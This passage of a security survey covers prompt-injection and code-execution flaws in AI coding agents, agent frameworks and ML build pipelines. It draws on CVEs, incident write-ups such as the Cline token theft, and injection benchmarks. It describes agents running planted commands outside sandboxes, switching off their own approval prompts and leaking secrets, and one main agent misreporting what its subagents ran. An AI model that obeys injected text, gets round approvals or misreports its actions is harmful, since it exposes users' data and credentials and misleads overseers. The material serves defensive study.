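Semantic Kernel's validator used a *blocklist*, a list of things to refuse. Blocklists work poorly in Python because code can often reach a dangerous function without using its usual name. Every value has a link to its own type, and code can follow links between types until it reaches one that can load modules. Microsoft also noticed that the validator didn't check one of Python's ways of looking something up, so an attacker could have used it to get even a forbidden name past the validator.

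A blocklist works only if its developer anticipates every route an attacker could use, including routes through libraries that other people will later update. AnyNode, the ComfyUI component tested in the TaintP2X paper, failed because its list omitted one function.

The new version of Semantic Kernel relies mostly on lists of what a filter may contain. Before running the filter, it converts the text into a *syntax tree*, a diagram of the code in which each node is one operation, such as a comparison or a function call. It accepts only certain kinds of node, certain functions, and one free-standing name, which refers to the record being checked. The lists can be short because a test such as "the city is Paris and the price is below 200" needs very few kinds of operation. An attack that nobody anticipated will probably use something not on the lists, so the validator will reject it.

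The one remaining blocklist covers the names of attributes that lead from a value to its type. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.9 and mentions only this part of the repair. The developers may have kept the blocklist because a filter must be able to read attributes like "city", whose names vary by application and can't be listed in advance.

The same approach would not work for PandasAI. Data analysis needs loops, imports and large libraries, so a list short enough to be safe would make the tool useless. PandasAI did have a permitted list, but it listed libraries, each of which gave access to much more. A permitted list works well when the task needs only a small part of the language. Otherwise, as NVIDIA concluded, developers have to assume that hostile code will run, and restrict what it can reach.

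### A tool exposed by mistake

The second flaw in Semantic Kernel let attackers escape a sandbox without breaking the sandbox itself. A plugin in the framework runs model-written Python in an isolated session on Microsoft's cloud, separate from the machine that hosts the agent. Two helper functions run on that machine and copy files into and out of the session.

In the .NET version of the framework, a label on the download function offered it to the model as a tool. The model could choose where on the host to save a file, and the function did not check the location. An attacker could have the model create a malicious program inside the sandbox and copy it to a host folder whose contents Windows runs when the user next signs in. In both the .NET and Python versions, the upload function accepted any file on the host, so an attacker could copy login keys into the sandbox.

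Microsoft removed the label in version 1.71.0, which alone stops the attack because the model can no longer call the download function. Microsoft also added a check that the file will go into a permitted folder, for developers who call the function from their own code. The corresponding check on uploads is optional. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* suggested filtering the arguments of both functions for anyone who couldn't upgrade immediately.

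This kind of mistake would be hard to find in source code studies that looked only for calls such as exec. The download function was ordinary file-handling code that became dangerous only when the model gained access to it.

### Cortex Code and its connection to the data

Snowflake is a cloud platform where organisations store and query large amounts of data. In February 2026 it released Cortex Code, a command-line coding agent with a built-in connection to that data. *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes a flaw that the firm reported three days after the release.

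As in the failing training job, the attacker's instruction was in a README, this time in an open-source project that a user had asked Cortex Code to help with. The model requested the attacker's command, Cortex Code's command validation failed, and the command ran outside the sandbox without the user's approval.

The command could then use the login tokens that Cortex Code had stored on the computer. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a script copied all the tables in the victim's Snowflake account and then deleted them. If the victim had had more privileges, an attacker could have created accounts or locked out legitimate users. Snowflake lets users limit the role under which the agent runs queries, but this would not have contained the attack because the program itself still had the user's full access.

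In one run, Cortex Code handed the exploration to a second agent, which handed part of it to a third. The third agent ran the command. Some information was lost as the agents reported back, and after the command had already run, the main agent told the user that it had found a malicious command and advised against running it.

Snowflake fixed the flaw on 28 February in version 1.0.25, which installs automatically at the next launch. The flaw's official record, reproduced in GCVE's *Improper Command Detection Logic Allows RCE in Cortex Code Command-Line Interface* (2026), gives a severity of 8.3 and describes exploitation as "non-deterministic and model-dependent". PromptArmor's attack succeeded about half the time, though this figure is rough because PromptArmor doesn't give the number of attempts. That rate would still be enough for an attacker who plants text in a public project and waits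 for visitors. It also means that a developer can learn very little from a single failed test of an attack.

Cortex Code checked commands against a list of safe ones to decide whether to ask for approval, and this permitted list failed. In *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, a note on PromptArmor's report, Willison (2026) wrote that he had seen such lists in a number of agent tools and did not trust them at all. A complete validator is much harder to write for a shell than for a hotel search because a shell accepts a far richer language. Snowflake has since arranged for PromptArmor to test some features before release, starting with a virtual-machine sandbox for Cortex Code.

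### Notebook flaws that needed no manipulated model

Some flaws in agent software are unrelated to prompt injection, even though they involve the same tools. Two cases from notebooks show the difference.

Marimo is a Python notebook that can connect to MCP servers. Starting such a server means running a command, and Marimo allowed the notebook file to specify that command. VulnCheck's *marimo < 0.23.15 Code Injection via MCP Server Configuration* describes the resulting vulnerability (CVE-2026-75149, severity 8.7). When a user opened a malicious notebook for editing, Marimo ran the attacker's command without any involvement from a language model and before the user had run any of the notebook's code. Opening the file this way just to inspect it was enough to trigger the attack.

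Marimo fixed the flaw in version 0.23.15 by restricting notebooks to a list of permitted settings. According to Aviatrix, the software now treats a notebook's settings as content that an attacker may have written. The same release fixed a related flaw that let a notebook change the address of the user's AI service and so steal the key for it.

The second case involves jupyter-mcp-server, which lets an AI assistant read, edit and run Jupyter notebooks. In July 2026, Pluto Security found that the program's main interface required a password-like token but two interfaces added later did not. One of them controlled which notebook server the assistant was connected to. The later interfaces also did not check where requests came from, so a malicious website could reach them through a visitor's browser. The two flaws scored 7.3 and 9.3 for severity.

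Pluto Security demonstrated the consequences with Claude Opus 4.8. The assistant read a confidential customer list and prepared a summary. The researchers then switched the connection to their own notebook server, and when the user asked the assistant to save the summary, it saved the file to that server. In a second demonstration, they showed the assistant a copy of the victim's notebook with one figure changed, then switched the connection back. The assistant wrote the false figure into the real notebook.

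Neither demonstration ran a command on the victim's computer, so this wasn't arbitrary command execution. The flaw still matters to machine learning teams because a false number in a notebook can end up in a report or influence the choice of model. Training the model to resist injected instructions would not have helped, because the attack contained none. The maintainers released version 1.0.3 five days after the report, with a single check that covers all the added interfaces.

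Microsoft (2026) reached a similar conclusion in the next post of its series, about a prototyping tool for agents. If an agent can browse untrusted pages and connect to privileged programs on the same computer, those programs must check who is calling them. Developers have often assumed that connections from the same machine are safe, but an agent with a browser undermines that assumption.

### The dispute over blame

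Microsoft's researchers blame the Semantic Kernel framework for trusting what the language model produced. They do not fault the model, which they describe as "behaving exactly as designed" when it turns a request into a tool call. They say developers should treat any tool argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. Pluto Security makes the same argument about the Jupyter flaws, and its case is stronger because nobody had manipulated the model.

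JFrog places the root of the problem in the model, calling the mixing of instructions and data a "by-design weakness". CERT/CC likewise traces the PandasAI flaw to the difficulty of separating code from data in chatbots and agents, although it also criticises PandasAI for trusting generated code. Official records can disagree about the cause of even a single flaw. JFrog attributes the Vanna flaw to the model's inability to tell instructions apart, while the record of Tong Liu's report lists the lack of a sandbox as the root cause.

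The repairs support Microsoft's view. Developers fixed these tools by changing the software around the model, and no account mentions retraining a model. Removing a single label closed the file-writing flaw, even if the model could still be tricked. NVIDIA's stand-in test also supports this view, because the filter in PandasAI was inadequate regardless of what the model did.

But Microsoft's rule works only when a developer can say what a safe argument looks like. A city name is easy to check, while a coding agent's shell tool takes a whole command as its argument, and engineers use the tool because they want the model to choose the command. In the failing training job, validating the command might not help, because the engineer could have wanted the same command.

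Despite their different wording, both sides accept that attackers can steer today's models and want developers to plan for it. They disagree about whether this is a defect that model makers should be expected to fix. The answer matters most for general-purpose agents, where careful programming can limit an attack's damage but can't remove its cause.

### Severity and frequency

A case report shows that an attack was possible against a particular version in a particular configuration, and gives an idea of the worst outcome. The severity scores are less reliable than they look, because different assessors can rate similar consequences very differently. For example, two flaws in PandasAI each let an attacker run any code through a chat message. The 2023 flaw scored 9.8, while the 2026 flaw scored 6.9 on a newer version of the scale and 7.3 on the older one.

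None of this shows how often criminals use these flaws. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, adds a note on exploitation to many CVE records. The table combines those notes with similar information from other sources.

| Flaw | Required a manipulated model | Exploitation on record |
|---|---|---|
| Vanna, CVE-2024-5826 | Yes | Proof of concept only |
| PandasAI, CVE-2026-4998 | Yes | Proof of concept only |
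| Semantic Kernel, search filter | Yes | None |
| Semantic Kernel, file writing | Yes | None |
| Cortex Code, CVE-2026-6442 | Yes | None |
| Marimo, notebook settings | No | Proof of concept only |
| Marimo, open terminal, CVE-2026-39987 | No | Known attacks |

The Vanna entry comes from GCVE's *Remote Code Execution via Prompt Injection in vanna-ai/vanna* (2024). Microsoft (2026) recorded no exploitation of the search filter vulnerability and judged exploitation unlikely, despite its severity score of 9.9.

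Marimo's open terminal is the only flaw in the table with known attacks. It was a conventional flaw: an intruder who found a vulnerable server on the internet could exploit it without manipulating a model. According to GCVE's *marimo Affected by Pre-Auth Remote Code Execution via Terminal WebSocket Authentication Bypass* (2026), outsiders could open a command line on a Marimo server without logging in. OSV links to the flaw's entry in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and to an article about attackers using it within ten hours of its disclosure.

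Seven flaws are too few to show that attackers avoid prompt injection. Many of the notes on exploitation were also written very soon after the records were published. CISA marked Cortex Code's exploitation as "none" 11 minutes after Snowflake published the record, though nearly seven weeks after the fix. That note means the agency knew of no attacks at that moment.

Attacks of this kind may also be hard to notice. An agent runs a malicious command with the same tool and account it uses for normal work, and the makers of open-source libraries generally can't see what happens on their users' machines. Microsoft advised organisations that had used the vulnerable versions of Semantic Kernel to search their logs for suspicious programs the agent had started. If they found any, they were to treat the machine as compromised and replace every credential the agent could reach.

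## Demonstrations and incidents involving coding agents and build pipelines

Coding agents such as Cursor, Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot can run commands with a developer's permissions. To exploit this, an attacker may need only to place malicious text where an agent will read it, as NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* demonstrates. Machine learning teams use these agents on their training code and, increasingly, in their automated builds.

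A *build pipeline* automatically tests, packages and releases software when a project changes. On GitHub, a code-hosting site, each automated job runs on a machine called a runner, which is usually temporary. Microsoft (2026) notes that a runner may hold cloud credentials, keys for outside services and tokens for publishing packages. A team that retrains its models automatically may also keep its registry credential on a runner. These jobs used to follow a fixed script, but some now include an agent that reads what strangers have written about the project and decides what to do next.

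### Files in the repository

Hostile text can be in the project the agent is working on, as it was in the attack on Cortex Code. In 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, showed that Claude Code and Codex could run an attacker's program when a user asked them to check a third-party library for security problems.

An agent can also write to files that control its own behaviour, so an approval rule stored in such a file gives little protection. GitHub Copilot had a flaw, CVE-2025-53773, that let the agent change its own settings. Injected text could make it turn off approval requests and then run commands without asking anyone. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025.

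*Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), an AWS bulletin, responds to posts on the security blog Embrace The Red about prompt injection in two Amazon coding tools. The tools could run certain commands, such as file searches, without the user's confirmation. The attacks required an open chat session and a malicious file that the user had deliberately accessed. Invisible characters could disguise some of the attacks.

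Some malicious repository files can run commands without involving a model. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's code editor plugins. If a developer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in its configuration files could run automatically. Marimo made the same kind of mistake in how it handled notebook settings.

### Issues and pull requests

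On GitHub, an *issue* is a message that reports a problem or requests a feature, and a *pull request* is a proposed change to the code. Public projects generally let anyone with an account submit either one. Cursor was especially likely to read them because its system prompt described them as useful sources of information about the code.

To test this route, NVIDIA's researchers created PyCronos, a fake Python library for data analysis, and tried to take over the computer of a developer working on it. They planted an issue reporting a fault in a feature that did not exist. The issue included a command for reproducing the fault, but the command was designed to download and run the researchers' program. Anthropic's Computer Use Agent, a demonstration release that works from images of the screen, ran the command when a user asked for help with open issues. Anthropic had warned users about prompt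 injection and told them to keep the agent in an isolated environment. Cursor read the text of the same issue, warned the user and refused to run the command.

The researchers then put their program in a Python package and opened a pull request that made PyCronos depend on it. When a user asked Cursor to review open pull requests, the agent fetched the change and installed the required packages to test it. The installation ran the program, which gave the researchers remote control of the computer.

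Cursor's refusal in the first test therefore gave limited protection. The pull request did not need to contain a suspicious command, because installing packages is a normal part of testing a change. A human reviewer who installed them would also have run the program, although a careful one might have looked up the unfamiliar package first. The second test is therefore better evidence of the danger of letting an agent act alone than of a model's tendency to follow planted instructions. The test also depended on Cursor's auto-run feature, which lets the agent run commands without approval.

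Agents in build pipelines often read such messages with nobody watching. Microsoft found a flaw in Claude Code Action, Anthropic's software for running its coding agent on GitHub's runners. When outsiders could trigger the agent, the software ran shell commands in a sandbox and removed secrets from the commands' environment. But the file-reading tool ran inside the agent's process, which still had the secrets. In Microsoft's test, injected text made the agent use this tool to read an API key and reveal it in a form that GitHub's scanner for leaked credentials did not recognise. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and by 5 May Anthropic had blocked the tool from reading the sensitive files.

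The key could leak without the agent running a shell command, so the shell restrictions did not help. Every tool that can read secrets needs the same protection.

Checking who wrote an issue is not always enough. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes an attack in which the attacker edited a trusted user's issue after the automated job had started but before the agent read it, so the agent received hostile text under a trusted name. A job can avoid this by using the issue's text as it stood when the job was triggered.

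### Error reports

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. A web application sends its reports using a key that anyone can find in the page's code. Sentry considers this safe because the key can only be used to submit reports, not read them. However, a stranger can use the key to submit a report of an error that never happened.

In June 2026 the security firm Tenet described an attack that uses such false reports. Each report contained a section that looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent would fetch the reports through an MCP server and run the command in the false advice with the developer's permissions.

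*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when a prompt told them to ignore untrusted data. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the rate comes from controlled tests. It is not the chance that an attack on a given company would work, which also depends on whether the company's developers connect an agent to Sentry and what they let it do.

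Reports of the study disagree about what another figure counts. Muncaster writes that Tenet confirmed the attack against more than 100 real-world targets, whereas SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. If SC Media is right, many companies were using agents in a way that exposed them to the attack. Muncaster's figure could cover fewer companies, because one company could account for several targets.

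Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry added a filter for one particular string but declined to attempt a deeper fix, calling the problem "technically not defensible". Filters are unreliable here because an error-tracking service has to accept text from outside, and attackers can reword that text to get past them. Developers can still limit what an agent may do after it has read an error report.

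Attackers can also reach an agent through training logs. In the failing training job, the agent read the log before it opened the README. If the script had printed the record it could not parse, anyone able to add records to the outside dataset could have put text in the log for the agent to read. An engineer who carefully checked the README would not have seen that text.

### Skills, plugins and tool descriptions

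Agents also read text that comes with their add-ons. A *skill* is a set of instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with code, and a *plugin* can add tools as well. Tool descriptions go into the prompt, so whoever writes one can address the model directly. Users usually choose these add-ons themselves, and the agent is supposed to follow much of the text in them.

*Plugin4Shell*, a report by the security company AIR, describes a test of how far a malicious add-on could spread. AIR's researchers built a malicious skill, a type of add-on for agents, which became popular and reportedly gave them control of more than 26,000 agents. That figure is AIR's own count, and the company sells a vetted marketplace for add-ons. The experiment is evidence that many users will install a stranger's skill. It is weaker evidence about injected text, since a skill can include code and AIR describes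 the attack as planting code in a trusted marketplace.

### The Amazon Q extension, July 2025

Researchers chose the target in these demonstrations and usually owned it, but in the Amazon Q case an intruder attacked a product that people were using. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant, and one version of it is an extension for the code editor VS Code. The extension's build pipeline settings contained a GitHub token with excessive permissions. The intruder used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the code automatically became part of version 1.84.0.

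The planted code ran when a user started the extension and was designed to call Amazon Q's command-line agent, according to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. A syntax error made the call fail. The code therefore changed nothing in customers' systems, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the release and issued version 1.85.0. Its bulletin does not report how many people had installed the bad version.

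In this case, the intruder got in with a poorly restricted token, and ordinary code then tried to start the agent. The intruder evidently hoped to use the agent for attacks afterwards, but prompt injection played no part in the break-in and did not cause any command to run.

The flaw was scored 5.1 for severity on the newer scale and 4.0 on the older one. These scores are low for a case in which an outsider got code into an official release, because they apply to the planted code, which did not work. A more careful intruder with the same token could have done much more damage.

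### The Cline package, February 2026

Cline, an open-source coding agent, had a pipeline in which injected text could lead to a published release. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an automated job that had Claude examine each new issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that any GitHub user could open an issue and that the agent handling it could run shell commands. The job copied the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt. Cline later called this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

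The job had no permission to change Cline's code or publish a release, but it shared a *cache* with a nightly job that published test versions. A cache is a store of files that jobs keep to save time. Someone who could run commands in the first job could replace files in the cache, and the nightly job would then run the replacements on a machine that held its publishing tokens.

In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) describes how he discovered this and explains that the tokens for Cline's nightly releases could also publish its regular releases, including an extension that Cline said had passed five million installs. Khan tested the first step on a copy of the project, and Claude ran the planted command in every attempt.

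Many machine learning pipelines also pass files from one job to the next. In the failing training job, the company could take the registry credential away from the coding agent and still be vulnerable. If the agent can write to a folder of cached packages or prepared data, and the nightly job loads that folder while holding the credential, an injected command can plant code there that reaches the registry when the nightly job runs.

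Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, but it did not act. The copy he had used for testing was public. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched an archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue opened on the real project on 28 January. Its title contained an instruction much like Khan's. The person who opened it had renamed it "user error" and closed it about five minutes later. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly job failed several times in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a sign of cache tampering.

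Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable job within half an hour. It also began replacing its publishing tokens, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. The next day an anonymous person told Khan they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens. On 17 February someone used the exposed npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

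The only addition to the package was an install script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the monitoring firm StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. The release came from a user account and lacked the cryptographic proof of origin that earlier releases from Cline's automated pipeline had carried. The package was downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it, roughly eight hours after its release. The number of people affected is uncertain, since one person can download a package several times and automated builds download packages too.

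Cline judged the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious. Likhith considered OpenClaw dangerous to install without the computer owner's permission, because it keeps running in the background and can have access to the terminal and the whole disk. Bargury thought the culprit was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw. The day before, the same GitHub account had attacked a test project at the software company New Relic, using a conventional command injection that involved no model. Even if the motive was harmless, the same install script could have delivered malware.

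On the computers of people who downloaded version 2.3.0, npm ran the install script automatically, so the command ran without injected text or a model's decision. Injected text in Cline's pipeline very probably did lead to the theft of the token. Bargury attributes the theft to the author of the January issue with high confidence, and the dates fit. Some doubt remains because the evidence consists of the recovered title and later traces, and the program that the title pointed to has been deleted. Khan, writing before Bargury's investigation, called the issue-handling job the most obvious way in but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it.

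Cline has since removed the agents that handled issues and stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular run of the build pipeline.

### The jqwik maintainer's instruction, May 2026

In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java programs, added an undisclosed instruction to the project for coding agents to delete the tests and code that used jqwik. The news site Ars Technica described the maintainer as fed up with "vibe coders", people who let AI write most of their programs.

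AI Now reports that Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but that other agents did not. It does not report how many projects were affected. Agents that failed to notice the instruction may not have carried it out, so this is weaker evidence of damage than a report of deleted files. The case does show that someone released a destructive injection to real users, unlike an attack on a researcher's test project.

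It also shows a limit of checking where software comes from. The proof of origin that was missing from Cline's altered package would have been valid here, because the legitimate owner wrote the text. In the failing training job, the outside group that maintains the dataset can likewise write whatever it wants in the README. A company may trust that group to supply good data without wanting it to give instructions to the company's agents.

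### Supply-chain attacks that don't involve injection

Attackers also put malware directly into machine learning software through *supply-chain attacks*, which reach victims through software they already use. In 2026 they compromised LiteLLM, a library for calling many language models, and PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training neural networks. The attack on PyTorch Lightning was an attempt to steal credentials. AI Now also mentions Megalodon, a campaign that tampered with more than 5,500 GitHub repositories in May 2026.

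Malicious code in a package can run whether a person or an agent installs it. Counting these compromises as prompt injections would exaggerate how often attackers have succeeded by manipulating a model. Agents may still increase the damage by installing packages that nobody has reviewed, as Cursor did in NVIDIA's test. The remedies are mostly the usual ones for software packages, such as waiting a few days before adopting a new release, which Likhith recommends because people detect most attacks of this kind within 24 hours.

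Plugin4Shell, which AIR disclosed in September 2026, is another flaw in how software reaches an agent. To stop a harmless plugin from turning malicious later, a marketplace can review one version of its code and pin it by recording the *commit hash*, a string that identifies that exact version. The agent should then install only the pinned version.

AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked what they had received. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request lead to different code. The agent would install that code and report that it had the reviewed version. The attack did not require the user to click on anything or the attacker to persuade a model of anything.

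The fix is to compare the installed code with the pin and stop if they differ. Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes by 21 September, but Microsoft had not. Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. AIR wrote that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, which is an estimate of how many ran the affected software, not how many an attacker reached.

A marketplace can't fully solve this problem, because the agent fetches the code on the user's computer. A machine learning team could make the same mistake with a model or dataset. Recording the hash of an approved version helps only if the program that loads the file checks the hash.

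### Attacks and exposure in the field

Outside these well-documented cases, people also appear to be trying prompt injection against real projects. Microsoft began its research on Claude Code Action after seeing attempts in public repositories that used AI tools from several vendors, but it did not publish how many it saw. In one attempt, the attacker hid text in an issue so that a person viewing the page would not see it but the model would.

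Another attempt got further. It targeted a copy of a major open-source documentation project, where an agent could respond to new issues by proposing changes to the files. The attacker disguised the instructions as a feature request, and the agent added malicious code to a page. If someone had accepted the change and published the page, the code could have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test which attacks worked. The injected text controlled an agent's tools outside a researcher's laboratory, although the agent edited a file and did not run the attacker's command on the build machine.

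Attackers can also automate the search for targets. In late February 2026, a bot called HackerBot-Claw looked for badly configured build pipelines in projects at Microsoft, the software company Datadog and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. The Next Web reports that it also tried to inject instructions into a Claude-based code reviewer through a configuration file. A bot can try many projects with little effort, so even an attack that usually fails could be worth attempting.

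There are few published counts of such attempts. Infosecurity Magazine reported in April 2026 that researchers had found ten prompt injection payloads in the wild aimed at AI agents. The finding shows that attackers are writing these payloads, but estimating how common they are would require knowing how many pages the researchers searched and how likely their method was to detect hidden text.

The larger numbers come from security companies and mostly measure something other than successful attacks by criminals.

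| Reported by | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Muncaster, on Tenet's study | 2,388 organisations | Organisations with a working public Sentry key that would accept a false error report |
| AIR | More than 26,000 agents | Agents that AIR says it controlled through its own malicious skill |
| AIR | 925 skills and 134,000 agents | Skills hijacked through their source repositories, and the agents affected |
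| Likhith | About 4,000 downloads | Downloads of the altered Cline package |

Tenet's figure of 2,388 organisations counts places where an attacker could plant text, which is only the first of the four links from text to command. These organisations had not necessarily been attacked. The count would also include organisations whose agents never read error reports, because a public key doesn't reveal whether developers use coding agents with Sentry.

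AIR's figure of 925 skills is closer to a count of compromised add-ons, but it is based on control of the repository behind each skill. Whoever controls the repository can change what agents download, which is a reason to distrust the skill but doesn't mean that all 925 contained malicious instructions. The figure also doesn't give the proportion of skills that are dangerous, which depends on how many AIR examined.

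Scans of MCP servers need to be interpreted with the same care. A vulnerable server contains a programming flaw that its author may not have intended, while a malicious server was built or altered to harm its users. Most of the source code studies looked for vulnerable servers, so their results can't be used to estimate how common malicious ones are.

### Uneven disclosure

The Cline case is unusually well documented because much of the evidence was public. Bargury could recover the deleted issue from a publicly searchable archive, and Khan could inspect the failed jobs without Cline's help. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, lists five reports on the case. An attack on a company's private training code would leave most of its traces in that company's logs, which outsiders could not see.

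A company that investigates may still get the facts wrong at first. On 11 February Cline told Khan that none of the old tokens worked, and it discovered its mistake only after someone used one. It has since published a detailed account of the error. AWS was much briefer about Amazon Q, and its bulletin omits how many customers had the altered extension. Security firms, by contrast, have an incentive to report large numbers of exposed agents, because high counts make their products look more necessary.

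Incidents are good evidence that an attack is practical. The Cline incident, for example, is strong evidence that a planted issue title can be dangerous outside demonstrations. But incidents are poor evidence of how often attacks happen or how many fail, because failed attempts usually go unreported and successful ones may go unnoticed. None of the three incidents is known to have altered a dataset or a trained model, but this is only weak reassurance because few outsiders could have detected such a change in a private pipeline.

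## Experiments on how often agents carry out injected commands

Experiments can show how often attacks succeed, which incidents cannot, because researchers make a known number of attacks and record every outcome. They usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Published rates for coding agents range from 0% to almost 100%, and two studies from 2026 found rates of 0% and 61% for Codex alone.

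### How researchers build a test

A typical test needs a legitimate task, planted text, a goal for the attacker and a way to check the result. To turn the failing training job into a test, researchers would plant a paragraph in the dataset's README and ask an agent to repair the job. The attacker's goal might be to copy a made-up credential to a server the researchers control. The researchers would then check whether the credential had arrived and whether the job ran again.

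They also check the repair because an attack can fail just because the agent is bad at completing tasks. Hofer and colleagues found that fewer attacks succeeded against Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, than against the similar-sized Qwen3-4B, but Gemma3-4B also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

Researchers make sure that the agent receives the planted text and has a tool that could do the damage. They therefore measure how often an agent complies once an attack has reached it, which is different from the chance that an attack on a particular company would succeed.

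*INJECAGENT* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first benchmarks (fixed sets of tests) for indirect injection. It combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In one, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an attacker's instruction to book an appointment. The tools were simulated, and each test started just after the agent had received the hostile text. The researchers then looked at what the agent tried to do next.

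An agent built on GPT-4 complied with injected commands in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the researchers added a stock phrase telling it to disregard its earlier instructions. A version of GPT-4 trained to call tools complied about 7% of the time with or without the phrase. For Claude 2, the phrase lowered the rate from 11% to 3%. These models are long out of date, but the Claude 2 result still shows a problem with benchmarks that use fixed attacks, since the same wording can raise compliance in one model and lower it in another.

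AgentDojo, which several later studies use, simulates an office email and calendar system, a bank, a travel booking service and the workplace chat program Slack. It has more than 900 combinations of user tasks and attacker's goals. The planted text appears where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an email. Afterwards, a program checks the environment to see whether, for example, money has moved.

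This check is more reliable than asking a language model for a verdict. When Hofer and colleagues used a model to judge attacks on Qwen3-4B, only about half of the attacks it rated successful had worked. AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, which helps distinguish agents that resisted the attack from agents that could not have carried it out. But moving money or sending an email differs from running a command, and none of AgentDojo's four settings is built around a shell.

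### Code interpreters

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) tested agents that write and run code in 25 risky scenarios, such as listing sensitive files, with 30 test cases for each. The attack could arrive in the user's message, in a tool's output, after a faked conversation history in which the agent had already obeyed a harmful request and been praised for it, or through a hidden rule in the system prompt that a trigger word activated.

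The agents ran in containers. After each test, a program checked for altered files and unexpected processes, so an agent that apologised but ran the code anyway counted as a success for the attacker.

The experiment included 57,000 tests on two agents. OpenInterpreter gives the model direct access to the terminal, while OpenCodeInterpreter scans the model's code for forbidden operations and runs it in a sandbox. In the 21,000 tests that used ordinary language, attacks succeeded 73.3% of the time with a faked history, 71.8% through tool output, 59.4% through the user's message and 20.3% through the system prompt.

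The figure for tool output overstates how often the models obeyed, because in the OpenCodeInterpreter tests Ba and colleagues replaced the model's code with the attacker's just before it ran. The model could not refuse, so those tests measured the scanner and the sandbox. In the OpenInterpreter tests, they put the hostile text in the results of earlier code, and the model had to write the harmful code itself. Across 750 tests per model, these attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 68.7% on GPT-4o and 58.3% on GPT-5-mini. Even these tests may have been easier for the attacker than a planted README, because the paper defines the attack as replacing the tool's output rather than hiding a sentence inside a useful document.

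GPT-5-mini refused only 18.1% of the attacks through tool output. In another 23.6%, it went along with the attack, but the program found no harmful change. A benchmark that counted everything except a refusal as a successful attack would have reported a success rate of 82%.

OpenCodeInterpreter's extra protection made little difference overall. With GPT-3.5 Turbo in both agents, the average attack success rate was 63.2% on OpenInterpreter and 60.0% on OpenCodeInterpreter. The success rate of attacks with a faked history was 20 percentage points lower on OpenCodeInterpreter, but attacks through the system prompt succeeded more often there.

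The form of the request mattered more. Requests that described a harmful program step by step in English succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for requests that contained the program's code. A filter that searches incoming text for dangerous code would not find any in the English version.

### False advice in error messages

Earlier experiments on coding agents, including AIShellJack, planted hostile text in outside development resources before the agent began work. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead gave the attacker control of a running service that the agent had to use.

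The agent's task was to repair a failing test in a small to-do list application. The test called a service that belonged to another team, and the service returned an error message with false advice on how to recover. Following the advice meant taking one of ten harmful actions, such as installing the attacker's package or sending a fake login key to an outside server. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the action, not if it merely printed the command.

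Fu and colleagues ran 15 trials for each combination of ten actions, five models and four programming languages. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of the 3,000 trials (94.8%). The agents installed the attacker's package every time, which is especially worrying because installing a package can run code, as it did in NVIDIA's attack on Cursor. Even against GPT-5.4-mini, the most resistant model, the attacks succeeded 86.3% of the time.

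The researchers then took three of the actions and delivered exactly the same text in different places:

| Where the agent read the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document in the project | 4 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| A log about the failure | 16 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
| An error message returned by the service | 42 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

The researchers told the agents to consult the relevant source in every trial, so the agents had not simply missed the text in the document. A more likely explanation is that an agent in the middle of a repair treats an error message as guidance on what to do next. The success of Tenet's false error reports is consistent with this explanation.

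In the failing training job, the README corresponds to the weakest of these places and the training log to a stronger one. If the script downloaded its data directly from the outside group's server, an attacker who controlled that server could inject commands through its error messages, the strongest of the three places.

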